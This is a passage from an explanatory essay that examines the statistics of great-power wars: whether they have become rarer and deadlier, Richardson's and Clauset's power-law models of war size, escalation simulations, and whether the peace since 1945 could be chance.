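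The model does not fit the world wars well, because in both most soldiers joined up after the fighting began. The data are also yearly, so they can't show which state mobilised first. Cederman seems to regard the question as unsettled. He has since co-written *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025), which opens by saying that scholars "lack a clear understanding" of how some wars become so large.

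### Were earlier wars just as deadly?

The Israeli military historian Azar Gat agrees that great-power wars have become rarer but denies that they have become worse. In an essay for the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, Gat dates the decline from 1815. Over the next hundred years, industrialising countries, including undemocratic Austria and Prussia, fought about a third as often as they had in earlier centuries. The three longest periods of peace between great powers all came after 1815, and two of them ended before nuclear weapons existed. Gat credits industrial growth and trade for the decline, and treats the world wars as a huge exception that needs its own explanation.

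The wars of 1815–1914 were fairly light, which counts against the view that great-power wars became rarer because they had become ruinous. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 quickly and with light losses. Germany then fought no other great power for 43 years, though it should have tried again soon if governments fight whenever they expect to win easily.

Gat also argues that wars have not become more lethal relative to population. Rome lost about 50,000 of its 200,000 men of military age in the first three years of the Second Punic War against Carthage. Athens lost between a quarter and a third of its people in the Peloponnesian War. Germany lost between a fifth and a third of its people in the Thirty Years' War, a larger share than in both world wars combined.

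These are some of the worst-hit societies in history, so they don't show what a typical war was like. Plague caused much of the loss in Athens, and hunger and disease much of the loss in Germany. But these cases show that a war fought with pikes and muskets could devastate a country as thoroughly as one fought with tanks. Belarus, the modern extreme, suffered a similar loss in the Second World War, when perhaps a quarter of its people died.

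Levy's figures lead to a different answer because they divide soldiers' deaths by the population of all Europe. The Thirty Years' War killed about 23,500 of the great powers' soldiers per million Europeans, the First World War 57,600 and the Second 93,700. (The last two figures are somewhat too high because they include American and Japanese soldiers but not those countries' populations.) So Germans as a whole fared worse in the Thirty Years' War, but a larger share of Europeans died as soldiers in the world wars.

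Some researchers object to measuring violence by the share of a population killed. The anthropologist Dean Falk argued in Scientific American's *Steven Pinker: This Is History's Most Peaceful Time* that small populations can lose a larger share of their people without being more violent, since they may be the victims. On that view, the share measures people's risk of being killed but not how readily they fight.

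Gat's claim that wars have not become more expensive relative to wealth is harder to accept. Early modern rulers collected a far smaller share of their countries' wealth than the main combatants spent in the world wars. War debts did ruin the Spanish crown in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and the French crown in the eighteenth, but a government can go bankrupt while using only a small part of its country's wealth.

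The psychologist Steven Pinker takes a position between Levy's and Gat's in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He accepts that great-power wars became deadlier for more than four centuries, but argues that after 1950 their deadliness fell along with their frequency.

After Korea, every war on Levy's list set great powers against weaker opponents, so the reversal is not evidence of how many people a great-power war would now kill. The reversal also depends on whose deaths one counts. For the Vietnam War, Levy counts only American soldiers and gives 56,000 deaths. Cederman and colleagues count all sides and give 1.9 million, more than for any great-power war before 1914 except the Thirty Years' War and the wars of 1792–1815.

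### Do fewer wars make up for larger ones?

If wars become half as frequent and four times as deadly, expected deaths per year double, because ½ × 4 = 2. Expected deaths fall only if frequency drops by a larger factor than severity rises.

In Levy's data, whether fewer great-power wars meant fewer deaths per year depended on the period. Between the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, the number of wars fell by more than a third, but average deaths per war rose so much that yearly deaths more than quadrupled. Between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, wars became less than a third as frequent and only twice as deadly, so yearly deaths fell by about two-fifths. After 1900, yearly deaths rose twelvefold. Over the five centuries, the increase in deaths per war outweighed the decline in the number of wars, even after adjusting for Europe's population, but that result depends on the world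 wars.

A broader comparison would include murder. Homicide rates in Europe have fallen greatly since the Middle Ages, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, examined whether larger wars and atrocities had cancelled out this decline. He first published the comparison for GiveWell in *Has violence declined, when large-scale atrocities are systematically included?* (2015) and later adapted it for Cold Takes in *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*.

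Karnofsky took the hundred deadliest wars and atrocities from a book by Matthew White, spread each one's deaths evenly over the years it lasted, and divided by world population. From the fifth century BCE to the twelfth century CE, these events killed an average of about 10 people per 100,000 a year. From the thirteenth century to the twentieth, the average was nearly 60. The rate shows no clear trend within the later period. It was 98 in the thirteenth century, 105 in the seventeenth, 33 in the eighteenth and 81 in the twentieth.

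Adding homicide requires much guesswork, because records from before modern times come from only a few European countries and the United States. Karnofsky assumed 100 homicides per 100,000 people a year worldwide before the thirteenth century. On that assumption, early societies had a total violent death rate of about 110, roughly the same as the twentieth century's rate with homicides included. If the true early homicide rate was 30, the total was only about 40, and the twentieth century was far more violent.

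Karnofsky concluded in 2015 that large-scale violence had significantly, but probably not fully, offset the fall in everyday violence. The later version leaves open whether the offset was complete.

The death tolls are also very uncertain. Estimates for Genghis Khan's conquests run from 4 million to 40 million, and early records surely miss many smaller wars. White's list also includes slave trades, famines under colonial rule and killings under Stalin and Mao, so much of the rise did not come from wars between great powers. Karnofsky's comparison makes it plausible that stronger states reduced murder while making much larger catastrophes possible, but it doesn't show whether the two effects were equal.

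### What kind of "worse" does the evidence support?

Great-power wars have clearly become rarer. They have also become deadlier in absolute terms, mainly in two jumps, in the seventeenth century and in 1914, with fairly little change in between. The evidence that they have become deadlier relative to population is weaker. Military deaths did rise as a share of Europe's population, but almost entirely because of the two world wars. The worst-hit societies saw no such rise, since much earlier wars had killed similar shares of their people.

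The claim that great-power wars have become rarer but worse is best supported if "worse" means that more people could die. The support comes more from the growth of economies and weapons than from the record of past wars. Goldstein suggested that a new era may have begun around 1945, with even fewer great-power wars, each shorter and more severe than those before. The only sizeable test so far is Korea, where the United States did not use its atomic bombs and the great powers lost about 320,000 soldiers a year, roughly a seventh of the rate in the Second World War.

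## Why do a few wars dwarf all the others?

The two world wars dominate almost any average of war deaths because wars differ so much in size. The median interstate war in the Correlates of War data killed 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. In the 1940s, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson found that the sizes of wars follow a power law, so enormous wars are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve. He also found that wars begin at random times but at a steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process.

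Both patterns hold up fairly well in newer data. They describe how often wars grow large but don't explain how, which researchers have only recently examined with year-by-year death tolls. The best explanation so far is that large wars escalate, and that interstate wars, unlike civil wars, show no clear tendency to de-escalate once they become very bloody.

### Richardson's deadly quarrels

Richardson, a Quaker who had driven an ambulance in France during the First World War, wanted to test theories about the causes of war against data. From about 1940 until his death in 1953, he compiled a list of conflicts since 1820, starting with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and moving on to specialist histories. American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (2002) describes a refined version of the list, with 315 conflicts that each killed at least about 300 people. The list mixes civil and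 interstate wars because Richardson thought the line between them was often unclear. He also estimated deaths from murders, riots and raids, which he regarded as smaller quarrels of the same general kind.

Richardson measured each quarrel by its magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths. A murder with one victim has magnitude 0, and a war that kills a million people has magnitude 6. This scale suited the poor records, because historians might disagree about whether a war killed 400,000 people or 3 million, but both figures round to magnitude 6.

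Only the world wars reached magnitude 7. By Richardson's count they killed about 36 million people, or 60% of everyone who died in a quarrel of any size over those 130 years. Quarrels with one to three deaths, which were mostly murders, killed another 9.7 million. Everything in between, including the American Civil War and the Taiping rebellion, accounted for less than a quarter of the deaths.

Richardson then looked for cycles and trends in the dates. If wars begin independently at an average rate of *p* a year, the probability that exactly *n* of them begin in a given year is

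**P(*n*) = e^(−*p*) × *p*^*n* / *n*!**

where e is about 2.718 and *n*! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n* (0! counts as 1). The same formula describes radioactive decay and, in a famous early example, the number of cavalrymen who died from horse kicks. It matched Richardson's wars of magnitude 4 closely, and it also matched the dates on which wars ended. He saw no clear trend towards more or fewer wars. He did find a slight hint of contagion, in that one war may make it a little likelier that another will start.

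### The patterns in modern data

Clauset, a computer scientist, repeated the analysis with better statistical methods and the 95 interstate wars of 1823–2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, so *p* is 1/1.91, or about 0.52. Richardson's formula then gives no new war in 59% of years, one in 31%, two in 8% and three or more in under 2%. Under the formula, the chance of at least one new war in any year is 41%, even if none began in the previous ten years.

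Clauset tested each fitted model by simulating many data sets from it and counting how many fit the model as badly as the real record did. By the usual convention, a model fails if fewer than 10% do. The model of war sizes passed easily, with 78%, but the model of timing passed only narrowly, with 13%. No interstate war in the data began between 1828 and 1846, which is evidence against the timing model because a gap that long would have only about a 1% chance of appearing anywhere in the record if wars began at a constant rate. The gap may be partly due to the data set, which includes few states outside Europe in those years.

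Conflicts can look randomly timed across the world even if individual pairs of countries don't fight at random, because many pairs that each contribute a few conflicts at their own times together produce a nearly random sequence. In *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023) measured the time between the end of one militarised dispute and the start of the next between the same two states. Of the 2,369 intervals they found from 1816 to 2014, those between about 250 days and 55 years follow a power law. A Poisson process with the same number of short gaps would produce far fewer very long ones. Many pairs therefore have another dispute within a year or two, while others stay calm for decades. The power law doesn't necessarily mean that peace makes further peace more likely, since a mixture of hostile and friendly pairs could produce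 the same curve.

For the sizes of wars, a power law states that the relative frequency of wars with *x* battle deaths is proportional to *x*^(−*α*), where the exponent *α* sets how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. Clauset's estimate of *α* is 1.53 ± 0.07. It applies only to wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, which 51 of the 95 wars reached. Below that size the data curve away from the power law. Adding up all the wars of size *x* or more lowers the exponent by one, which gives the more useful formula

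**share of these 51 wars with at least *x* battle deaths = (*x* / 7,061)^(−0.53)**

For any size above the threshold, a war at least ten times that size is about 0.3 times as likely as a war of at least that size, because 10^(−0.53) is about 0.3. The formula matches the middle of the range well. It predicts that 27% of wars kill at least 26,625 soldiers, and a quarter of the 95 wars did. The table combines the formula with the average of one new war every 1.91 years.

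| Battle deaths of at least | Share of all interstate wars | Average time between such wars | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 45% | 4 years | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 14 years | over 99% |
| 1 million | 4% | 49 years | 87% |
| 10 million | 1.1% | 166 years | 45% |
| 16.6 million (Second World War) | 0.9% | 218 years | 37% |

By this fit, about one in eleven wars that reach 10,000 deaths also reaches a million. Cederman and colleagues estimated one in five for wars since 1789 with a great power on at least one side. Their data differ in other ways too, but wars that involve great powers plausibly have more potential to grow.

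Clauset illustrates power laws with an imaginary United States in which heights follow one but still average 1.7 metres. There, 180 million people are only 17 centimetres tall. Nearly 60,000 are as tall as the tallest man on record, who stood 2.72 metres, and one is as tall as the Empire State Building. Wars are even more unequal in size than these heights. The building is 140 times as tall as the record holder, and only about one in 60,000 of the people who reach his height also reaches the building's. Under Clauset's fit, about one in fourteen wars above any given size is at least 140 times that size.

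The same two rules fit the wars of a 180-year period in which the world's population, economy and weapons changed enormously. Clauset calls this "a profound mystery for which we have no explanation". This is surprising if one expects richer and better-armed states to fight ever larger wars. But with only 51 wars, a moderate change in either direction could easily go undetected.

### Why the average never settles

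With an exponent below 2, a power law has no finite average. If we sort wars into bands, each covering sizes ten times larger than the band below, each band has 0.295 times as many wars as the one below. But those wars are ten times as large, so the higher band contributes about three times as many deaths (10 × 0.295 = 2.95). Each new band therefore adds more deaths than all the lower bands combined, and the average grows without limit as more bands are included.

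If the exponent were exactly 2, every band would add the same number of deaths, and the average would still grow, though slowly. If it were above 2, each band would add fewer deaths than the one below. With an exponent of 2.5, for instance, each would add only about a third as many, and the average would level off. Clauset's estimate is below 2 by more than six times its margin of error, so the conclusion is fairly secure if wars follow a power law at all.

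The average size of the 95 wars on record depends mainly on the largest war so far and tends to rise as the record gets longer, so it isn't a stable property of war. Under Clauset's fit, a record with twice as many wars would typically have a largest war about 3.7 times as big and an average about 1.8 times as high. Between the very large wars come long runs of smaller ones in which the average drifts down, which is why Clauset tested whether the years since 1945 could be such a run.

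The average cannot be infinite, because no war can kill more people than exist. The power law must therefore stop holding above some size of war. Nobody knows what that size is, so the power law is a poor guide to the chance that a war would cause human extinction.

### The chance of another war as large as the Second World War

The figure of 37% in the table takes four steps to work out.

1. The Second World War killed 16,634,907 soldiers, which is 2,356 times Clauset's threshold. Since 2,356^(−0.53) is 0.0163, about 1.6% of wars above the threshold should be at least that large.
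2. Only 51 of 95 wars reach the threshold, so the share of all interstate wars is 0.0163 × 51/95 = 0.0088, or one in 114.
3. A century brings 100/1.91, or about 52, new wars. The expected number as large as the Second World War is therefore 52.4 × 0.0088 = 0.46.
4. The Poisson formula gives the chance of none as e^(−0.46), or 0.63, which leaves a chance of 0.37 for at least one.

Clauset's own estimate is higher, at 0.43, with one such war every 161 years on average. It differs because he averaged the results of many models instead of relying on a single best exponent. He fitted each model to a random sample drawn from the 95 wars, in which some wars appeared more than once and others not at all.

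Averaging raises the answer because a lower exponent adds more to the chance than an equally higher one takes away. If the true exponent is 1.46, the lower end of Clauset's margin, the same four steps give a chance of 0.55. If it is 1.60, the upper end, they give 0.23. The average of these two chances is 0.39, slightly above 0.37. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the threshold, which also changes from sample to sample.

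The averaged figure is better because it accounts for more of the uncertainty. Clauset reports it as 0.43 ± 0.01, but the real uncertainty is far larger than that margin. A small change in the exponent moves the estimate from about a quarter to more than a half. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that war sizes follow a different curve.

### Do war sizes really follow a power law?

The main alternative to the power law is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a war's size follows a bell curve. It also has a heavy tail, and the two curves can look almost identical over the range of wars that have happened. Beyond that range, though, probability falls faster with size under the log-normal, and the average war size is finite.

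*War size distribution* (González-Val, 2015) compared the power law and the log-normal on 447 wars from the Correlates of War data. The power law fitted wars of at least 9,540 deaths, with an exponent of 1.74, but the log-normal fitted about equally well. In a separate analysis of the conflicts in each year from 1989 to 2010, the power law failed in 8 of the 22 years, though some of those samples were small. Most of the 447 wars were civil or colonial, so the result does not directly challenge Clauset's fit for interstate wars. It does suggest caution about the far end of the curve, where the two distributions differ most and there are hardly any wars.

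This uncertainty has little effect on estimates of the chance of a war that kills a million soldiers, because several such wars have happened. It has more effect for a war as large as the Second World War, since there has been only one, and the most for anything larger.

Both curves can arise if a war's size changes each year by a random proportion instead of a fixed amount. González-Val found that conflicts mostly grow this way, although growth slowed faster in those that began with more deaths.

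### How repeated growth produces giant wars

Suppose that half of all wars end each year, and that deaths in the rest rise to 3.7 times their previous level. The sizes of these wars would roughly follow the power law that Clauset found, in which half as many wars reach a death toll 3.7 times as high, since 3.7^(−0.53) is almost exactly a half. Without anyone planning a giant war, a few wars would grow far larger than the others because they happened to last through several rounds of growth.

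An early model in *Stochastic Models for the Duration and Magnitude of a “Deadly Quarrel”* had a similar structure. At every moment, a war had some probability of causing another death and some probability of ending. With suitable formulas for both probabilities, the model reproduced the sizes and lengths of Richardson's 315 wars. But many mechanisms can generate a heavy tail, so a good match to the final totals does not show that wars grow this way. To show that, researchers need to know how the fighting changed during each war.

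A war can become large because it is intense from the beginning, lasts a long time or escalates. To separate these causes, Clauset and colleagues used PRIO's estimates of battle deaths for each year from 1946 to 2008 in a 2025 preprint, which *Science Advances* published in August 2026.

Length alone explains little of the variation in size among civil wars. The Ethiopian government and the Oromo Liberation Front had fought for 25 years by 2008, with about 650 deaths, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million people between 1946 and 1949. Length matters more in interstate wars. Among the 95 on record, it statistically accounts for 45% of the variation in size (on a logarithmic scale), and none of the very largest was short. The preprint's statement that "large wars are not unusually long" therefore seems too strong for interstate wars.

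The study measures escalation by dividing each year's deaths by those of the year before. A factor of 2 means that deaths doubled, and a factor of 0.5 means that they halved. If *x*₁ is the number of deaths in the first year and *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on are the factors that follow, the total is

**total deaths = *x*₁ × (1 + *λ*₁ + *λ*₁*λ*₂ + *λ*₁*λ*₂*λ*₃ + …)**

Suppose a war kills 10,000 people in its first year, and deaths in the next three years are 3, 1 and 0.5 times those of the year before. Its yearly deaths are then 10,000, 30,000, 30,000 and 15,000, or 85,000 in all. If the first factor is 10 instead of 3, the total is 260,000. An early jump also raises deaths in every later year, unless something brings the fighting back down.

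Real conflicts show changes of this size. In Guatemala's long civil war, deaths ran at about 2,000 a year, rose to 10,000 in the early 1980s and then fell back. In Afghanistan, deaths dropped from around 30,000 a year to 5,000 after Soviet troops left.

Annual deaths in civil wars stayed the same in 44% of 1,415 year-to-year comparisons. Much of this stability is an artefact, because PRIO has only a multi-year total for many conflicts and divides it equally among the years. When deaths did change, they were about as likely to rise by a given factor as to fall by it. Each further year of war brought roughly a 10% risk that deaths would double and a 1% risk that they would rise tenfold or more.

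These risks build up over a long war. If each year is independent of the last, a war that lasts five years has four chances to escalate. The chance that deaths double at least once is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and the chance of at least one tenfold rise is about 4%.

Many political scientists think that fighting teaches each side how strong the other is. As the sides learn, they should find it easier to agree on terms, so wars should de-escalate over time. Clauset and colleagues argue that their result counts against this, and that wars may keep escalating because neither side trusts the other to keep a bargain. The symmetry supports only limited conclusions, however, because the data include a factor only when a war continues for another year. If two governments learn enough to make peace, their war drops out of the data, and the fall to zero deaths does not count as de-escalation.

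### Why large civil wars subside and interstate wars may not

Civil wars that kill more than about 500 people a year tend to become less deadly the next year, and the tendency grows stronger as the death toll rises. Clauset and colleagues suggest several reasons but do not test them: a civil war draws its fighters from a single country, rebels cannot usually tax or conscript as a government can, and both sides may tire or come under pressure from abroad.

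Interstate wars in the same data show no such tendency. Above 500 deaths a year, the average factor stays close to 1, so even a very bloody war is about as likely to get worse as to get better. Governments can raise taxes, call up more men and bring in allies, as they did in 1914, when a crisis between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew in most of Europe within weeks.

Much of the argument depends on this contrast, but the interstate evidence is limited to 97 year-to-year changes from 18 conflicts, compared with 1,415 from 188 civil wars. A modest tendency for interstate wars to de-escalate could easily go undetected in so small a sample. Some of the de-escalation seen in civil wars may also be regression to the mean, since an exceptionally bloody year is usually followed by a less bloody one.

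### Can escalation reproduce the sizes of past wars?

Clauset and colleagues next simulated wars to test whether changes like these produce realistic totals. For each simulated civil war, the computer picks a length at random from the lengths of real civil wars and a first-year death toll from their first years. It then picks a factor for each later year from those seen in real civil wars of similar intensity. The simulated totals closely match the real ones, though the model has no adjustable numbers.

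For comparison, they also multiplied each first-year toll by the length of the war, as if the fighting stayed equally deadly throughout. This produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. It produced about the right number of the very largest wars, but only because it left out the tendency of large civil wars to subside. The comparison is good evidence that escalation matters, but it is a less demanding test than it may appear because the lengths, first-year tolls and factors all come from the same wars whose totals the model has to match.

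There were too few interstate wars to build a separate model, so Clauset and colleagues adapted the civil-war model and compared the results with the 95 wars of 1823–2003. They used the lengths of real interstate wars and let factors apply equally to small and large wars. The table shows the three main versions.

| Version | First-year deaths | Change each year | Match with real wars |
|---|---|---|---|
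| No escalation | Total deaths in wars that lasted one year | None | Too few large wars |
| Ordinary escalation | Civil-war figure × 20 | One factor | Fairly close, but slightly too few of the very largest |
| Amplified escalation | Civil-war figure × 20 | Two factors, or one factor squared | Close, including the very largest |

Amplified escalation fits best. Clauset and colleagues take this as a sign that fighting may escalate faster between states than within them. The preprint describes this version as multiplying two factors drawn for each year in the main text, but as squaring a single factor in the appendix. Squaring is more extreme because it always turns a tenfold rise into a hundredfold one, while two separately drawn factors may cancel out.

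The data don't clearly show that interstate wars escalate faster. Another version in the appendix uses only one factor a year but replaces the recorded factors with a smooth curve, which removes the artificial years of no change. It fits about as well as amplified escalation, so ordinary escalation may fall short only because PRIO's averaging hides some of the variation in real wars. A version with three factors a year also fits well, so the totals don't narrow down the speed of escalation much.

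The multiplier of 20 is another weakness. Clauset and colleagues chose it to reflect the larger scale of interstate wars rather than deriving it from the model. They cannot check it directly because they have no first-year death tolls for most of the 95 wars. Without an adjustment of this kind, the simulated wars would start at the size of civil wars.

The preprint by Clauset and colleagues calls escalation both necessary and sufficient to explain how large wars become large. The published abstract is more cautious, calling it the "primary mechanism" for large conflicts but only a "plausible mechanism" for Richardson's law. The softer wording fits the evidence better, since several versions of the model produce similar totals.

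### What the model leaves out

Even if the model is right, it is little help in predicting how large a particular war will be. Clauset and colleagues simulated civil wars starting in 2025 in China, India, the United States and Nigeria, with first-year deaths based on each country's population. The most common result was about 50,000 deaths in China or India and 10,000 in the other two. But most of the simulated wars caused between 1,000 and a million deaths, and a war in a smaller country could easily be deadlier than one in a larger country.

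A government that starts a war faces the same uncertainty about how destructive the war will be. This might deter a government that takes the worst outcomes seriously. But a government might also go ahead because the most likely outcome looks bearable, and then end up in a larger war than any it had planned for.

The model leaves out weapons, wealth, technology and the decisions that make a war escalate. It applies factors from 1946–2008 to wars since 1823, which assumes that wars fought with muskets grew in the same way as wars fought with jets. Yearly figures also hide changes within a year. A nuclear exchange could kill more people in a day than most wars do in a decade, and no war in the data resembles one.

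The 1% yearly risk of a tenfold rise is therefore an average over past conflicts, most of them civil wars, and not an estimate for a war between today's great powers. We can't tell from the historical factors whether today's arsenals would make such a war grow faster or end sooner.

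## Could the peace since 1945 be luck?

The peace since 1945 could be luck. If major great-power wars still broke out as often as they have over the past five centuries, about one in five eighty-year periods would pass without one. Most studies of larger sets of wars also find that chance could explain the peace. But these tests are weak and could easily miss a real fall in the risk of war.

### Eighty quiet years

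If major great-power wars start about twice a century, the chance of one starting in any given year is about 2%. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of eighty years without one is 0.98⁸⁰, or 20%. The American political scientist Bear Braumoeller did the same calculation for seventy years in *Only the Dead* (2019) and got 24.3%. Both figures are well above the 5% threshold below which researchers usually reject chance as an explanation. The rate of two a century is estimated from only about ten wars, so the table also shows results for one and three.

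| Major great-power wars per century | Chance of 80 quiet years | Quiet years needed to reach the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | about 300 |
| 2 | 20% | about 150 |
| 3 | 9% | about 100 |

Pinker also used Levy's list of wars, and put the chance of 65 years with only one war between great powers, the Korean War, at one in a thousand. When 80,000 Hours asked about this estimate, Braumoeller replied that Pinker had counted wars involving only one great power. That is true of some of Pinker's figures but apparently not of this one. Levy lists 63 wars between great powers from 1495 to 1945, a rate of about nine every 65 years. At that rate, the Poisson formula gives a 0.1% chance of one or none, which matches Pinker's figure. Pinker and Braumoeller disagree because Pinker counted every war between great powers, however small, while Braumoeller counted only those that drew in most of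 the great powers.

Pinker's figure is good evidence that great-power wars have become rarer since 1495, but they had already become rarer long before 1945. Levy counts only eight between 1816 and 1945. At that rate, the chance of at most one great-power war in eighty years is about 4%, just below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. I would not rely on this result, because leaving out the small Soviet-Japanese war of 1939 raises the chance to 7%. The calculation also assumes a steady rate, which looks doubtful because four of the eight wars fell between 1853 and 1871.

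The 20% is the chance of eighty quiet years if the yearly risk stayed at 2%, not the chance that the peace is luck. Suppose instead that something after 1945 cut the yearly risk to 0.5%. Eighty quiet years would then have had a 67% chance. Someone who thought in 1945 that the two rates were equally likely should now give the lower one a 77% chance. So the quiet years are some evidence of a safer world, even though they fail the conventional test.

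### Are large wars of any kind rarer?

There have been too few major great-power wars for us to learn much more from them, so Clauset studied large wars between any states. His test, first published in 2018, uses the 95 interstate wars of 1823–2003 and has three steps.

1. Call a war "large" if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, which puts it in the top quarter. States began 19 such wars in 1823–1939, one every 6.2 years, and five in 1940–2003, one every 12.8 years.
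2. Simulate a new history. Each of the 95 wars keeps its starting date but gets a new size, drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. The same size can come up more than once.
3. Repeat this many times and count the histories that contain a spell as calm as 1940–2003 (at most five large wars in 64 years) or as violent as 1914–39 (at least ten in 27 years).

Clauset found a calm spell of this kind in about 62% of the simulated histories and a violent one in about 11%. By this test, neither the world wars nor the peace that followed them needs a special explanation.

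The 62% is the chance of such a calm spell occurring anywhere in the 181 years. For 1940–2003 alone, the long-run average of one large war every 7.5 years implies 8.5 large wars, and the Poisson formula gives about a 15% chance of five or fewer. This stricter test is fairer if there was a reason, independent of the death tolls, to expect a change around 1945, and the invention of nuclear weapons is such a reason. Even so, 15% is well short of statistical significance.

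The test also can't show whether states started unusually few wars, because every simulated history has the same number of wars on the same dates. It can only show whether wars became unusually small. Its threshold of 26,625 deaths is also low for judging the risk of a third world war.

Clauset then asked how long the calm would have to last to count as a real change. If large wars continued at the post-1940 rate, the calm would have to last until about 2103. With no large wars at all after 2003, the date would be only a few decades earlier, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has already ruled out that scenario.

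Large wars are so rare that it takes a long time to tell a lasting decline from luck. In the 64 years to 2003, there were three or four fewer than the long-run average implies, and a count of this size commonly varies by about three through chance alone. If that calmer pace continued for another century, there would be about 13 large wars over the full 164 years, compared with nearly 22 at the long-run average. The shortfall would then be about nine, while the usual chance variation would still be under five.

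Braumoeller found it reassuring that he and Clauset both arrived at roughly 150 years. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Braumoeller assumed no major great-power war at all, while Clauset assumed that large wars would continue at a slower pace.

Clauset concludes that the process that generates wars may have changed since 1945, but not dramatically. That conclusion depends on whether halving the risk of a large war would count as dramatic, because the test would have missed a change of that size. Large wars came half as often after 1940 as before, and the test cannot distinguish that drop from chance. Clauset also suggests that peace among the European powers may have coincided with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia. The worldwide total could then look steady even if the great powers had become much less likely to fight each other.

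### Does a longer record help?

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts over two thousand years, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans to the war against Islamic State. Pasquale Cirillo is a statistician, and Nassim Taleb is a former trader known for *The Black Swan*, a book about rare events. Each conflict killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. The list includes civil wars and a few mass killings by governments, such as Stalin's. Cirillo and Taleb also scaled each death toll up to today's population, so the 13 million deaths they give for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China become about 390 million.

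As with Clauset's interstate wars, the fitted curve has no finite average, although no real death toll can exceed the world's population, which was 7.2 billion in 2015. The standard methods for heavy tails need data without an upper limit, so Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale. They replaced each death toll *Y* with

**φ(*Y*) = *L* − *H* × ln((*H* − *Y*) / (*H* − *L*))**

where *H* is the upper limit of 7.2 billion, *L* is the smallest death toll in the analysis and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula barely changes a war that kills 73 million people, their figure for the Second World War, which becomes 73.4 million. But 3.6 billion deaths become 5 billion, 99% of humanity becomes 33 billion, and everyone becomes infinity. They fitted a curve to the stretched numbers and converted the result back into real deaths, which gives a finite average that they call the shadow mean.

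For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths in today's terms, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths. The shadow mean, which estimates the true average from a curve fitted to past wars, is about twice that, at 36.9 million. The recorded average is probably too low, as is usual with such a heavy-tailed distribution, but it's harder to say by how much. The shadow mean assumes that the curve also holds for wars that kill billions, which nobody can check. It also measures how bad war could be at any time, so it can't show whether the danger has changed since 1945.

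Cirillo and Taleb looked at the waiting times between large conflicts. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths were 93 years apart on average, though individual gaps typically differed from this average by more than a century. If such conflicts come at random, the chance of sixty years without one is about even. Scaling death tolls for population cuts the average wait to 35 years and the chance of sixty years without such a conflict to about 18%. The gaps between large conflicts since 1500 show no trend and look like those of a random process with a constant rate.

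The early data are a serious weakness. The list has 504 conflicts since 1500 and only 61 from the fifteen centuries before, so it must leave out most early wars. Cirillo and Taleb reply that historians are unlikely to have missed a war with a million deaths, at least in Europe, Asia and Africa. If historians did miss some, the estimated average wait between such wars is too long, which makes the recent calm look more ordinary than it was.

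They also reran the analysis 100,000 times with some conflicts removed at random, and the tail nearly always stayed just as heavy. This is good evidence about the tail but much weaker evidence about trends, because removing conflicts at random does not reproduce the way the record gets thinner further back in time.

Cirillo and Taleb criticize Pinker in a plainer paper, *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*. They compare him to the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was "steadily declining" and wondered how much of the credit belonged to moral feelings. The next hundred years included both world wars. They think Pinker likewise explained a decline before establishing that there was one.

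They also criticise Pinker's data. His toll of 36 million for the An Lushan rebellion relies on tax registers that shrank partly because the officials who kept them had scattered. He also treated more than a century of Mongol invasions as one event, although historians list between 12 and 55 separate conflicts. These criticisms are fair, but their own list counts the Three Kingdoms period in China as a single sixty-year conflict with about 38 million deaths, nearly a fifth of humanity at the time.

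Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat disputed the argument in a joint letter to the magazine *Significance* in 2016. Pinker had already suggested in his book that wars could look randomly timed even if the underlying rate was falling. Cirillo and Taleb dismiss this as unsupported, but it is statistically correct, because a test for a steady rate can easily miss a slow fall when events are rare. Cirillo and Taleb's plot of all conflicts since 1500 shows a clear rise, which they suspect comes from better record-keeping. If so, better records could also hide a real decline.

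Cirillo and Taleb conclude both that humanity seems "as belligerent as always" and that "we cannot say", but their evidence supports only the second conclusion.

### Are states slower to fight, or wars less likely to grow?

Braumoeller, who died in 2023, thought that a decline of war could mean several things and tested them separately. One is that states have become less ready to start a conflict. He measured this as

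**conflict rate = conflicts begun in a year / opportunities for conflict in that year**

An opportunity is a pair of states that could realistically reach each other. Williams's online textbook *Is War Disappearing?* shows how much the count depends on the definition. The data for 1816 contain 506 pairings of states, counting each pair in both directions. Keeping only neighbours and pairs that include a major power leaves 248, and using a formula co-developed by Braumoeller that also accounts for distance leaves about 199.

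Wars are too rare for this test, so Braumoeller relied mainly on disputes in which both sides used force. An early draft also counted one-sided attacks. Pinker objected that a warship firing missiles at a country that cannot hit back is unlikely to start a war, and Braumoeller changed the rule to require force by both sides.

He then looked for dates at which the rate changed. For each candidate date, a computer compared the rates before and after it, then shuffled the data thousands of times to see how large a difference chance would produce. The table gives the results as he described them to 80,000 Hours.

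| Period | How readily states started conflicts |
|---|---|
| 1815 to about 1850 | Less readily than in the following years, while the great powers consulted each other in the Concert of Europe |
| 1850s and 1860s | More readily, with a slight drop afterwards in some versions of the test |
| Early Cold War | Quite readily |
| After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 | Less readily in some versions |
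| After the Cold War | Less than half as readily as before |

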